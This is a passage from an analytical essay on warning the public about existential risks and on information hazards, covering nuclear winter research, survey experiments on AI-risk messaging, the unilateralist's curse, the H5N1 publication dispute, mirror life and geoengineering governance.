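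Turchin and Denkenberger complain that the Doomsday Clock "communicates only emotional impact". That is a fair criticism of the number, but the statement published with it gives reasons and recommends specific actions, such as new talks on nuclear arms. An Associated Press report in Newsday (2026) describes the *Bulletin* as a "science-oriented advocacy group", and some of the recommendations are openly political. For example, the board asks Congress to repudiate what it calls President Trump's war on renewable energy. The Clock is better understood as a yearly warning from experts who want governments to change course than as a measurement.

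### The dispute over nuclear winter

Carl Sagan described nuclear winter to the public in October 1983, in a magazine distributed with Sunday newspapers, about two months before he, Richard Turco and their colleagues published the research in *Science*. Their model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, so it could not calculate how winds would bring warmer air from the oceans. It predicted temperatures far below freezing in the interiors of continents.

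Three-dimensional models soon showed milder cooling. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider wrote that the effect of a nuclear war would be more like autumn than winter. Sagan's side suffered another setback in 1991. They had warned that smoke from burning oil wells in Kuwait might damage harvests in Asia, but most of the smoke stayed too low to do so.

The original warning about nuclear winter may have influenced policy while other scientists were already revising the forecast. In *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*, Ingram (2023) writes that there is strong evidence that the warning affected Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev when they discussed arms control in 1985 and 1986.

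Turco and other researchers returned to the subject in 2007 and calculated that a war between India and Pakistan could cause a nuclear winter with far fewer weapons than researchers had thought necessary. A group at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, modelled such a war in 2018 and found that it would probably not have global winter effects. Each side criticised the other's work in print.

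For the forecast to hold, bombs have to set cities on fire, the fires have to produce a lot of soot, and the soot has to reach the stratosphere, where no rain can wash it out. The soot then has to stay there long enough to ruin harvests, and governments have to fail to share the remaining food. In 2017, sunlight heated smoke from wildfires in Canada and lifted it as high as 23 kilometres, and some of it stayed in the stratosphere for more than eight months. Ingram says this strongly supports the case for nuclear winter. But the wildfires don't show how much soot a bombed city would produce.

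In 2022 another group estimated that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could starve five billion people within about three years. It also found that a much smaller war, using weapons with about 0.1% of the two countries' combined explosive power, could starve hundreds of millions. A few degrees of cooling can ruin a harvest without freezing the ground, so the milder temperatures projected in 1986 do not rule out a famine.

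Governments have asked for new assessments of the effects of nuclear war. The United States Congress ordered one from the National Academies of Sciences in legislation for 2021. *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons* (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United Nations General Assembly has also voted for a study, the first by the United Nations since the 1980s.

Sagan and his colleagues were right to publish a possible danger that few scientists had examined, and the criticism led to better models. But they should not have let the public take one early result as the likely outcome. Most people never heard about the correction or the later research. In Ingram's survey of Britain and the United States, more people said they knew a lot about nuclear winter from the 1980s than from recent studies.

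### What information about nuclear war changes

Ingram also tested whether learning about nuclear winter would change people's views. He recruited 1,500 people in each country and, for one minute, showed half of them two infographics with figures from the 2022 study. Everyone then read invented news reports in which Russia exploded three nuclear weapons in Ukraine and killed at least 15,000 people. Participants said how strongly they would support various responses, including a nuclear strike on Russia.

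In Britain, 18.1% of people who had seen the infographics supported a nuclear strike, compared with 20.8% of those who had not, according to the University of Cambridge. In the United States, the figures were about 18% and 21%. Ingram describes these differences as reductions of 13% and 16%, which is correct but sounds larger than a drop of about three percentage points.

He also says the results are statistically significant. On a standard test, the difference is significant at the usual 5% level when the two samples are combined, but not in either country alone.

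The American result came entirely from Democrats, 96 of whom supported a strike without the infographics and 66 with the infographics. Among all other Americans, 62 supported a strike without the infographics and 65 with them. Ingram emphasises the large effect on Democrats, whose party held the presidency, but the information does not appear to have persuaded anyone else. The infographics also showed deaths from the explosions themselves, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of learning about nuclear winter.

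Other experiments have found that information about the consequences reduces support for nuclear weapons. The War Prevention Initiative summarises two surveys of Americans in which vivid descriptions of the harm lowered support for a nuclear strike, as did an explicit risk of retaliation. Outside an experiment, people also hear arguments for using the weapons. Scott Sagan and Valentino (2025) therefore studied how Americans respond to conflicting information in *Atomic Arguments and Counter-Arguments*. According to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, a Stanford summary of their work, attitudes can shift with the arguments people encounter in press reports and with the presentation of conflicting information.

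Public opinion may influence decisions about using nuclear weapons, even though the public doesn't make them. In a survey experiment with British members of parliament and British and American officials, high public support made participants notably more willing to endorse a nuclear first strike on a country without nuclear weapons. It had less effect on their views about retaliation.

Overall, there is little research on this subject. Kause and colleagues searched for studies of how people have responded to nuclear weapons since the end of the Cold War. They screened 18,505 search results and found only 256 suitable articles. Many were by researchers who did not work together or build on one another's results.

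### Large numbers, and something to do

A warning about billions of deaths may have less effect than its author expects because of psychic numbing, the tendency to feel little more about a very large number of victims than about a smaller one. Turchin and Denkenberger expect the public and politicians to react much the same way to extinction and a catastrophe with survivors, since the danger to each person is similar. The survey by Schubert and colleagues partly supports them, since most members of the public who read its basic version did not find extinction uniquely bad. Coleman and colleagues asked Americans about the death of a single city and found that a comparison can help people grasp the scale without changing their priorities.

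Frightening people is also not always enough to make them act. According to protection motivation theory, which psychologists have applied to nuclear weapons and many other dangers, people are more likely to act on a threat if they also believe they can do something effective about it. A flood warning can tell people to leave home, but a warning about a nuclear winter or a hostile artificial intelligence rarely contains an instruction that one person can carry out. In an American survey reported by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023), 21% of respondents wanted to be more involved in the issue of nuclear weapons. A message that told them how to take part might affect them more than one that only frightened them, but none of the experiments described here compared the two.

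Even a message with a clear instruction can have side effects. *Can nudges save lives?*, a Japanese study of disaster evacuation messages, surveyed 5,598 people in March 2019 and reached 4,254 of them again eight months later. At that point, 11% said one of the messages repelled them, compared with 3% for another. The more repellent message also made 17% feel pressure from other people, compared with 8% for the other. Researchers who measure only the immediate response cannot tell whether a warning will still persuade people months later or leave them resenting it.

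### Warnings about artificial intelligence

Critics often say that warnings about extinction from artificial intelligence distract from harms it already causes, such as biased decisions and false information. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines about catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence. Others read headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none.

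The headlines about catastrophe raised participants' rating of the technology's capacity to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. In the first experiment, the rating of its capacity to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points, whereas it should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people from those harms. Participants in every group thought the immediate harms more likely than the catastrophic ones.

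One result in the second experiment pointed the other way, with people who read the catastrophic headlines rating the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and chance alone could make three or four appear true at the 5% level. The effect did not recur in the third experiment, which had more participants.

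The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines warning of extinction do not make readers care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions immediately, so they did not test whether years of such headlines would. The experiments also did not test whether these warnings change what journalists cover, donors fund or legislators regulate, although much of the competition for attention takes place in those decisions.

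A longer discussion may change more minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes and then answered objections from Kestin and questions from the audience. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance that artificial intelligence would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment if companies developed it largely unimpeded.

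The audience's median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from one range to the next. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. A third of the audience raised their estimates, 7% lowered them and the rest did not change theirs. The estimates of those who had known little about the subject moved most, by 12 points on average. Of ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

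This is weak evidence about the wider public. The audience had chosen to attend, there was no control group, the speaker co-wrote the study, and participants answered the second survey straight after hearing him. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and add that participants may have felt social pressure to give higher estimates after the talk. Reading material on AI safety had less effect on experts surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), where P(doom) is the probability a person assigns to a disaster caused by AI. Their concern increased slightly, but the change could have been due to chance.

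Poll results also vary with who answers. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from artificial intelligence should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in 2024, and 93% of the audience at the Harvard event agreed before the talk began. None of these respondents had to choose between priorities, whereas participants in the ranking by Coleman and colleagues did.

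*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) recommends that campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health instead of extinction. It argues that concern about everyday harms can create public demand for wider controls. This fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people consider immediate harms more likely. But campaigners could win public support for laws that protect workers or children and still do little to stop anyone from building a dangerous system.

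Another method is to tell people what scientists agree on. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* compared about 3,500 people who read such a message with about 3,500 who did not. The message raised people's estimates of how many scientists agree that climate change is real by 0.47 standard deviations, so the average reader gave a higher estimate than about two-thirds of the control group. Researchers who want to warn about artificial intelligence have no such consensus to report. When a 2023 survey asked more than 1,300 AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment, the median estimate was 5%, but the average was 16.2% because a minority gave much higher figures.

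### Villains in disaster films

Kareiva and Carranza argue that films about environmental disasters make society look for existential risks in the wrong places. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh quote them as saying that films blame corporate greed or a flawed society, and that no major Hollywood film has blamed an environmental disaster on ignorance of how ecosystems behave. Kareiva and Carranza consider this ignorance the greatest environmental danger. Viewers of such films may assume that honest companies and better laws would be enough to prevent disasters, and overlook the risk of one that nobody intended or foresaw.

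The experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* made a similar complaint about artificial intelligence. One said that vivid stories make some dangers easy to talk about, but those dangers aren't necessarily the greatest.

These claims are about what films contain, and neither source shows that films change what audiences fear. Greed and ignorance can also combine, since a company that profits from clearing a forest has little reason to pay for research into the possible consequences. Films can at least make people notice a danger. Ingram links the greater public engagement with nuclear war in 1983 partly to *The Day After* and *Threads*, two dramas about its effects, though mass protests and a tense confrontation between the superpowers were also taking place at the time.

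### Alarmism and false reassurance

The editors of *Nature* wrote in 2023 that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", and urged people to discuss the present risks of artificial intelligence (AI) instead. A week later, an article in the *Washington Post* called existential risk from AI purely hypothetical. *Big Bang, Low Bar* was partly a reply to the *Nature* editorial.

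Critics who call warnings about existential risk alarmist make several complaints. Hoes and Gilardi's results weaken the complaint that the warnings are a distraction, at least for ordinary readers. The complaint that they are inaccurate has more support, because the first models of nuclear winter overstated the cold. Alarm can also do harm if governments act on it, for instance by evacuating people who were safe or taking emergency powers they do not need.

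Reassurance can be just as misleading. After the Fukushima accident, investigators found serious problems in how scientists had advised the Japanese public and officials, and people lost trust in scientists. Italian prosecutors put scientists on trial over reassuring statements made before the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. Scientists can correct an exaggerated warning, as they did in 1986, but nobody would survive an extinction to correct a false assurance of safety. This is a reason to report unlikely dangers, but not to overstate their likelihood. If everyone who warned of a hazard exaggerated it, governments could not tell which hazard deserved attention first.

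Some researchers fear that admitting uncertainty will make people stop listening. *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence* tested this fear with 1,034 British adults, who read one of two texts about building a nuclear power station. One text gave the government's arguments for the project, while the other gave both sides, stated the uncertainties and described the quality of the evidence. Openness did not reduce trust. A power station is a more familiar subject than extinction, so the result may not apply fully to existential risk. Openness also carries a separate risk when the details could help someone cause a disaster.

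A warning about nuclear winter could say that a war between India and Pakistan could cause famine in countries far from the fighting. It could add that the Los Alamos researchers think this unlikely, and that they and their critics disagree mainly about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. A minister could respond by buying food reserves without having to decide which model was right.

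## When publishing knowledge adds to the danger

A study of how a virus could become more contagious could help health officials prepare for an epidemic, but it could also help someone who wanted to cause one. A warning about nuclear winter, by contrast, doesn't make it easier to start a nuclear war. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, which can also do harm.

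### How true information can do harm

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a hydrogen bomb, whereas an idea hazard comes from a general idea that a skilled person could develop without further help. Sometimes knowing that something is possible is enough to create a hazard, as after Hiroshima, when every government knew that an atomic bomb would work.

An attention hazard can arise even when the information is already public. People who want to do harm have many possible methods, and a list of the ones experts fear most would shorten their search. This is awkward for existential risk researchers, whose work includes identifying the worst dangers and the weakest defences. Bostrom accepts that studying existential risk might do more harm than good, though he would like to believe it does not.

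He also describes a signalling hazard, in which working on a subject harms a researcher's reputation. If a subject attracts cranks, able scientists may avoid it and leave important questions unstudied. The disease specialists who would not let David Manheim quote them had a similar worry.

Dual-use research is done for benefit, but someone could also use it to cause harm. Almost any work in biology might qualify, so the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the United States government, uses a narrower term, "dual-use research of concern". *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons* describes this as work that could reasonably be expected to yield knowledge that someone could directly misapply, with broad consequences for health, farming, the environment or national security. This description is difficult to apply because nobody can be sure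 how a finding might help an attacker without knowing what attackers are planning.

Suppose a paper would help vaccine developers save an expected 500 lives, but would also add a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people. The expected loss is 100 lives, so publishing looks worthwhile. If the added chance were 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would be 1,000 lives and the paper would do more harm than good. Hardly anyone could estimate such a probability to within a factor of ten, so careful people with the same facts can reach opposite conclusions about whether to publish.

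### The unilateralist's curse

Such disagreements are more dangerous when any one person can publish alone. Suppose that ten groups have made the same discovery, and that releasing it would do more harm than good. Each group has a 5% chance of wrongly judging the release safe. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them releases it is:

1 − 0.95^10 = 0.40

Suppose ten groups each hold the same dangerous information and decide independently whether to publish it. If each group correctly withholds it 95% of the time, there is still a 40% chance that at least one will publish. With 50 groups, the chance is 92%.

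In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg compare this with an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the object's value. In their model, nobody is selfish or biased. Each group's estimate of the value of a release equals the true value plus a random error, and the group goes ahead with the release if its estimate is above zero. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single group has a 16% chance of wrongly going ahead. With four groups, the chance that at least one does is about 50%.

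One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits, but one person was enough, and the rabbits destroyed large areas of farmland.

The 40% figure depends on the groups making independent mistakes. If all ten relied on the same faulty safety report, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of a release would stay at 5%. Real groups fall between these two cases because they read the same journals but have different experience.

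Institutions also catch many mistakes before they do harm. In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) argues, for example, that a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug that might have side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to find such problems. He thinks the curse matters most for rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. His example of the first is experiments that make influenza viruses more dangerous. When critics objected, the researchers relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with similar priorities, a system that institutions had designed for ordinary research.

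### Shared decisions, deference and staged disclosure

The table shows how different rules would change the result for the ten groups, if their mistakes were independent.

| Rule | Chance of a harmful release | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Each group decides alone | 40% | – |
| One group decides for all | 5% | Everything depends on that group's judgement |
| Each group sets a stricter test, with a 0.5% chance of error | 5% | Groups also hold back some useful results |
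| Majority vote | About 3 in a million | Groups must find one another and confer |
| Any group can veto | Practically zero | One overcautious group can block a useful release |

The last rule creates the opposite problem. If a release would do good and each group has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, there is a 40% chance that at least one blocks it. Bostrom and colleagues compare this with the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution.

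A vote seems by far the best rule in the table, but it would do less well in practice because people often share mistaken beliefs. It can also be hard to arrange, because the groups may not know about each other and may have to share the dangerous information to discuss it. Someone also has to decide who may vote. If only groups able to make the discovery can take part, the vote leaves out those who decided years earlier that the work was too dangerous and never learned how to do it, as well as the people an accident would kill.

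Deference requires less discussion among researchers. They can follow a law, a journal's policy or the judgement of a chosen body, even if they privately disagree. Bostrom and colleagues point out that even letting the tallest person decide would remove the extra risk, though nobody would accept such a rule. However, the chosen body may be biased or incompetent. National laws can also shift the problem from researchers to countries, because the work may go ahead in whichever country judges it most favourably.

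Deference could also have silenced people who were right to speak. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, though most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a post on an online forum, notes that Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support their principle, but they suggest that people may remember the successful rebels and forget the failures. They also suggest that scholars in earlier centuries were too obedient, so a bias towards acting alone may have been useful then but harmful now.

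Staged disclosure means releasing information in steps. Authors might first publish their conclusions, then share the details with people who need them for defence, and publish those details once a defence is ready. This keeps some of the benefit of publication, but somebody has to choose who receives the details, and every recipient could leak them. A visible gap in a paper may also attract people who would misuse what is missing, since Bostrom warns that an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

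Scientists have sometimes stopped work until they could agree on rules. In 1974 American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975, where they agreed on safety guidelines. The field was small enough for its leading members to meet in one place. Such a meeting is harder to arrange when thousands of laboratories have the necessary skills.

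### The bird flu papers

In 2011, research groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin produced bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets, which are used to study how influenza might spread among people. The natural virus, H5N1, had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person. Fouchier's group sent its paper to *Science* and Kawaoka's sent theirs to *Nature*, and both journals accepted the papers after peer review.

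American officials asked the NSABB to review the papers before publication. As *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* describes, the board recommended that the journals publish them without details that could enable misuse. It had no legal power to enforce this. Supporters of full publication argued that health officials could use the findings to watch wild viruses for dangerous changes. Critics feared that someone would use the findings in an attack, or that a laboratory repeating the work would have an accident.

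In January 2012 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a voluntary pause in this kind of research that lasted about a year. In February a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured publishing both papers in full. The NSABB then reviewed revised versions and changed its recommendation in March, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The Dutch government had required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he sent his final version to the journal.

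Staged disclosure was therefore never tried. Officials had no working system for giving the missing details to the health agencies that needed them, and Fouchier had already described his work at a conference. It is also unclear how much removing the details would have reduced the danger. Biologists learn many techniques by practising them beside experienced colleagues, so an untrained attacker may get little use from even a complete written method. A skilled attacker might work out the missing parts.

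The dispute had more effect on later research than on the two papers. In March 2012 the United States government introduced a policy for reviewing dual-use research. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) notes that the policy covered all federally funded work, not only work funded by the health department. In 2014 the government stopped funding certain experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses, and in 2017 it ended that pause and began reviewing such experiments before funding them. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new pause on the most dangerous federally funded experiments until officials had written a stricter policy.

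Reviewing a project before it starts avoids the choice between suppressing a finished result and releasing it. In 2012 the bioethicist Ruth Faden and the vaccine researcher Ruth Karron called for an international body to do this, according to Relias Media's *Researchers weigh in on H5N1 research*. The American rules were narrower, since they depend on federal money and cannot stop a privately funded laboratory or one in another country. An early review can also miss results that researchers do not foresee.

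### Mirror life

Many molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and most of the sugars they depend on are right-handed. Mirror life would be life with both reversed. It does not exist, but scientists can already make some mirror-image molecules. This work might lead to drugs that last longer in the body.

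The danger would come from a whole mirror bacterium that could reproduce. Immune systems recognise molecules partly by their shape, so they might not respond to it, and the viruses and other organisms that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not attack it either. It could find less to eat, because many nutrients would have the wrong shape. But scientists who worry about mirror life think a robust enough bacterium could survive on the nutrients it could use, infect people, animals and plants, and spread uncontrollably.

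*Opening remarks* (Smith, 2025), a workshop talk on mirror life, quotes a 1992 letter in *Science* which warned that mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life. *Wired* raised a similar concern in 2010. Neither warning led to much action. In 2024 a working group that included synthetic biologists, immunologists and ecologists examined the question in detail. Several members had seen mirror organisms as a long-term goal of their field, but their own analysis persuaded them of the danger, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*.

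In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. They thought making one was at least a decade away and would require a large investment. The Straits Times argues that this delay gives governments time to prepare safeguards. Glickstein (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, similarly puts the possible date ten to thirty years away.

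Publishing the warning about mirror bacteria created an attention hazard, since it revealed to potential attackers that experts considered the bacteria unusually dangerous. But the general idea had been in print for more than thirty years, and nobody yet had a working method that attackers could steal. Experts also had to warn researchers in many countries who might otherwise have tried to make the bacteria for good reasons. In the bird flu dispute, by contrast, the warning came only after the experiments were over, and the finished papers contained details that some people wanted to withhold.

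The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) reports that hundreds of scientists, ethicists, security experts and others have since supported the need for safeguards at meetings at Asilomar and the Institut Pasteur in Paris. Further meetings followed in Manchester and Washington in September and October 2025, and in Singapore in September 2026. Carnegie also convened a policy group, led by four scientists and officials from the United States, South Africa, Europe and China, to recommend ways of preventing mirror life while allowing useful work on mirror molecules.

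The proposals range from funding rules to a moratorium on creating mirror organisms until someone can show that they are safe. The Straits Times also recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. A RAND strategy of July 2026, summarised in Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, urges the United States to work with China and other scientific powers on collective restraint. It argues that governments must act before the first mirror organism exists, because containing one afterwards may be impossible. A researcher could still ignore these recommendations and try to create one where neither funders nor national law prevented it.

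Some experts think the warning about mirror bacteria overstates the danger. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reports that one immunologist, Dr Perrin, thought the discussion had neglected how the immune system might respond, how complicated it is for bacteria to cause disease, and how many drugs might work against them. According to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни* ("The danger of mirror life"), a Russian-language news report, British government advisers have suggested that the reversed structure that might hide a mirror bacterium from the immune system could also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells.

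No one can directly test whether a mirror bacterium would be dangerous without creating one. Researchers can test how immune cells react to individual mirror molecules, but a whole bacterium might behave differently. The critics' arguments are a good reason to be less certain of disaster, but they do not show that making a mirror bacterium would be safe. Someone who thought the warning had only a 10% chance of being right could still support a ban, because the harm would be enormous and most of the medical benefits come from molecules that can be made without a living mirror cell.

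People disagree more about where a ban should begin. *Mirror Life* (2025) reports that *Nature* published a commentary by the biochemist Ting Zhu in September 2025 on whether research on mirror-image molecular biology should stop, shortly before the Manchester and Washington meetings discussed possible limits. A ban only on complete mirror organisms would leave medical research alone but allow scientists to come very close to making such an organism. An earlier limit would be safer but might stop useful work.

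The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund has supported many of the discussions. People who wrote the original warning organise meetings through the fund, which also asked the National Academies to hold a workshop in Washington, helped to pay for another there, and supports Carnegie's policy group. This doesn't make their conclusions wrong, but it means that the meetings are not fully independent confirmation of the warning.

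*Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that those who issued the warning do not think anyone is now trying to create mirror bacteria, and that some of them had worked towards mirror life before deciding against it. RAND, however, notes that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell. Even a few such laboratories could be enough for the unilateralist's curse to apply.

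### Responsible science

The scientists who gave up working towards mirror life did so although no law required it. Jo Husbands, who works on biosecurity at the United States National Academy of Sciences, wrote a paper for the 2018 special issue of *Futures* on how to encourage such decisions. She argued that people should present dual-use risk to scientists as part of responsible science, alongside research integrity and other ethical duties, instead of starting with security threats and legal obligations. This approach, she wrote, "makes scientists part of the solution". Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh explain in their introduction to the issue that scientists would then consider possible misuse as routinely as they avoid plagiarism.

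Husbands had made the same argument in an earlier article, *Responsibilities or Requirements* (2014), which contrasts what a scientist "must" do under the law with what a scientist "should" do as a member of a profession. She describes the two approaches as compatible and asks which to begin with when talking to people who have never thought of their work as a security problem.

*Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* cites research in countries including Britain, the United States, Kenya and Ukraine which found that life scientists knew little about how others might misuse their work, or about the treaty that bans biological weapons. Swiss researchers interviewed after the bird flu dispute had all heard of it, but few had considered whether their own work carried similar risks. Most of them still supported some regulation.

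The best evidence for Husbands's approach also comes from Switzerland. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* (Oeschger and Jenal, 2018) describes discussions with more than 40 representatives of most of the country's academic life science institutions. The participants thought a formal code of conduct too restrictive, but they welcomed efforts to raise awareness and to show that scientists take responsibility. The Swiss Academy of Sciences then produced a brochure for further discussion. The paper shows which approach the participants preferred, but not whether anyone who read the brochure changed an experiment or withheld a result.

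Governments have adopted the language too. Husbands reports in *Framing Biosecurity as Part of Responsible Science* that in 2013 the countries that belong to the Biological Weapons Convention agreed on the value of "using science responsibly" as a theme for education. This suggests that diplomats found the phrase acceptable, but it is weaker evidence than a change in laboratories would be. Researchers could get better evidence by giving similar groups of scientists the same facts in the two framings and later comparing how many in each group asked for a safety review or changed their plans.

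A phrase that everyone accepts can also hide disagreement. *Gene Drives in the U.K., U.S., and Australian Press (2015–2019)*, a study of how newspapers covered a method of spreading altered genes through wild populations, found that words such as "responsibility" drew attention away from uncertainty and unintended effects. Such words can also imply that scientists can regulate themselves. Gronvall, in a study of the bird flu dispute for the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that dual-use research is not just a problem for scientists. The unilateralist's curse supports her point, because one researcher who sincerely believes that publishing is responsible can undo the restraint of all the others.

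### The case against secrecy

Secrecy makes mistakes harder to find. Tegmark and Bostrom could spot the gap in the safety case for the New York particle collider because its reasoning was public. Dr Perrin could criticise the warning about mirror life because it was public too. If the warning had gone to only a few officials, they would have had no easy way to learn that some immunologists disagreed.

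Secrecy can also slow people trying to prevent a disaster. A vaccine developer, a hospital and a foreign health ministry may each need a finding, and the person withholding it may not know they exist. If the bird flu papers had appeared without the details, officials in countries where the virus was infecting people might have had to ask the American government for those details. The delay matters less if the withheld detail would help an attacker but not a doctor.

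Another objection is that secrecy lets a few people decide what everyone else may know. In 1979 the staff of *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and published it. They argued that nuclear secrecy let a security elite control policy without public scrutiny. Four governments are thought to have known the secret, and each had chosen to keep it, so the magazine was also clearly overriding the judgement of others. It could have criticised nuclear policy without explaining how the bomb worked, but it would have been harder to show that officials were exaggerating the need for secrecy.

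Hiding an idea may be impossible. The RAND strategy calls secrecy about mirror life "infeasible and destabilizing", because the materials and skills are available worldwide and rival countries might suspect one another of secret programmes. The argument is weaker for a method that only one laboratory knows, since withholding it could gain time. An advisory board that recommends withholding a method can still publish its reasons and votes, so that people who never see the details can judge whether it was too cautious.

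## Who is responsible for reducing existential risk, and who decides

The board that reviewed the bird flu papers had no legal power over the journals, and nobody consulted the people an escaped virus might have killed. Other existential risks raise the same problem, because a catastrophe would harm everyone, thousands of companies, laboratories and governments might contribute to it, and most of the people affected may not have been born yet. Sundaram and Mani think it is almost impossible to say with certainty who would be responsible for dealing with such a catastrophe, because there has never been one.

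Responsibility for an existential risk can mean having caused it (causal responsibility), having a duty to prevent it, or having to pay or go to prison afterwards (liability). Nobody sends an asteroid towards the Earth, for example, but a government with a space agency may still have a duty to deflect it, and a court could punish an official who hid the warning. Billions of people share causal responsibility for climate change, but most of them can do little to prevent its worst effects. Philosophers dispute how much weight future lives deserve, which partly determines how demanding the duty to prevent a risk is.

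### Scientists and the SPICE balloon

In *Geoengineering Tensions*, a paper for the 2018 special issue of *Futures*, Currie asks how much responsibility scientists can bear for a technology's effects. Making them responsible seems natural because they are often the first to see what the technology could do. Currie's example is SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering), a British project on cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight.

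The SPICE team planned to send up a tethered balloon with a kilometre-long hose and spray a little water. A larger version might one day have released reflective particles. In September 2011 the research council that funded the project postponed the launch because the team had not discussed it enough with the public. More than 50 campaign groups signed a letter demanding that the project stop. The team cancelled the launch in May 2012, citing the lack of rules for such research and a patent application by one of the investigators. According to a comment published by the Science Media Centre, the funders had agreed from the start that the test required enough public consultation, and the project never met that condition.

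The water was harmless, and the campaigners were mainly worried about what governments would do with the technology. According to Currie, they reasoned that research would make it possible to cool the planet, and that governments able to do this would cut emissions less. A second argument is that research would make cooling the planet possible when no international rules govern it, and that doing it without such rules would be disastrous.

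Both arguments depend on a prediction about governments. An atmospheric scientist can say how much material a field test could safely release, but has no special knowledge of how ministers will react and cannot control them. Currie therefore criticises two ways scientists have tried to answer the campaigners.

In 2015 the US National Research Council recommended replacing the term "geoengineering" with "climate intervention". It had good reason to, since the old term covers methods as different as planting forests and putting mirrors in space. The new name does little harm if the public exaggerates the danger, but it helps dangerous research escape attention if the public is right. Scientists are in no position to know which is the case.

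The other was to declare repeatedly that research on cooling the planet is no substitute for cutting emissions. Currie agrees that it shouldn't be, but the campaigners fear that governments will treat it as one anyway. Currie would put the pressure on governments instead, for instance by tying research to money for emission cuts and to progress on international agreements. A reviewer of his paper suggested training scientists to consider the politics of their work. Currie agrees in principle, but because few scientists work on anything so consequential, he would rather create specialist roles for people who understand both the science and the politics.

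He also worries that oversight drives researchers away. Field tests are expensive, working across disciplines can harm a young scientist's career, and a well-known cancellation discourages others from choosing the subject. Later events fit this worry. In 2017 a Harvard group announced a similar experiment, SCoPEx, and hoped to launch a balloon the following year. Legal Planet's *Reflections from a Member of the SCoPEx Advisory Committee* (2024) reports that the researchers cancelled it in 2024. But two cancellations don't show how many scientists stayed away, or whether they did so because of the oversight or because they shared the campaigners' doubts. The loss also matters only if the research would have made the world safer, which John Halstead concluded only tentatively.

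### Prosecution after a disaster

Courts increasingly assign responsibility after disasters. Binder (2018), in *The findings of an empirical study of the application of criminal law*, counted 48 criminal prosecutions over disasters other than terrorism before 2000, and 152 between then and September 2016. More than 60% of the later cases were in Asia and the Pacific islands, and India and China had the most. Most concerned structural failures or accidents at sea, and many of the defendants were government officials. Part of the rise may come from better records, since older trials are harder to find than those reported online. The count also doesn't show what share of disasters led to a trial.

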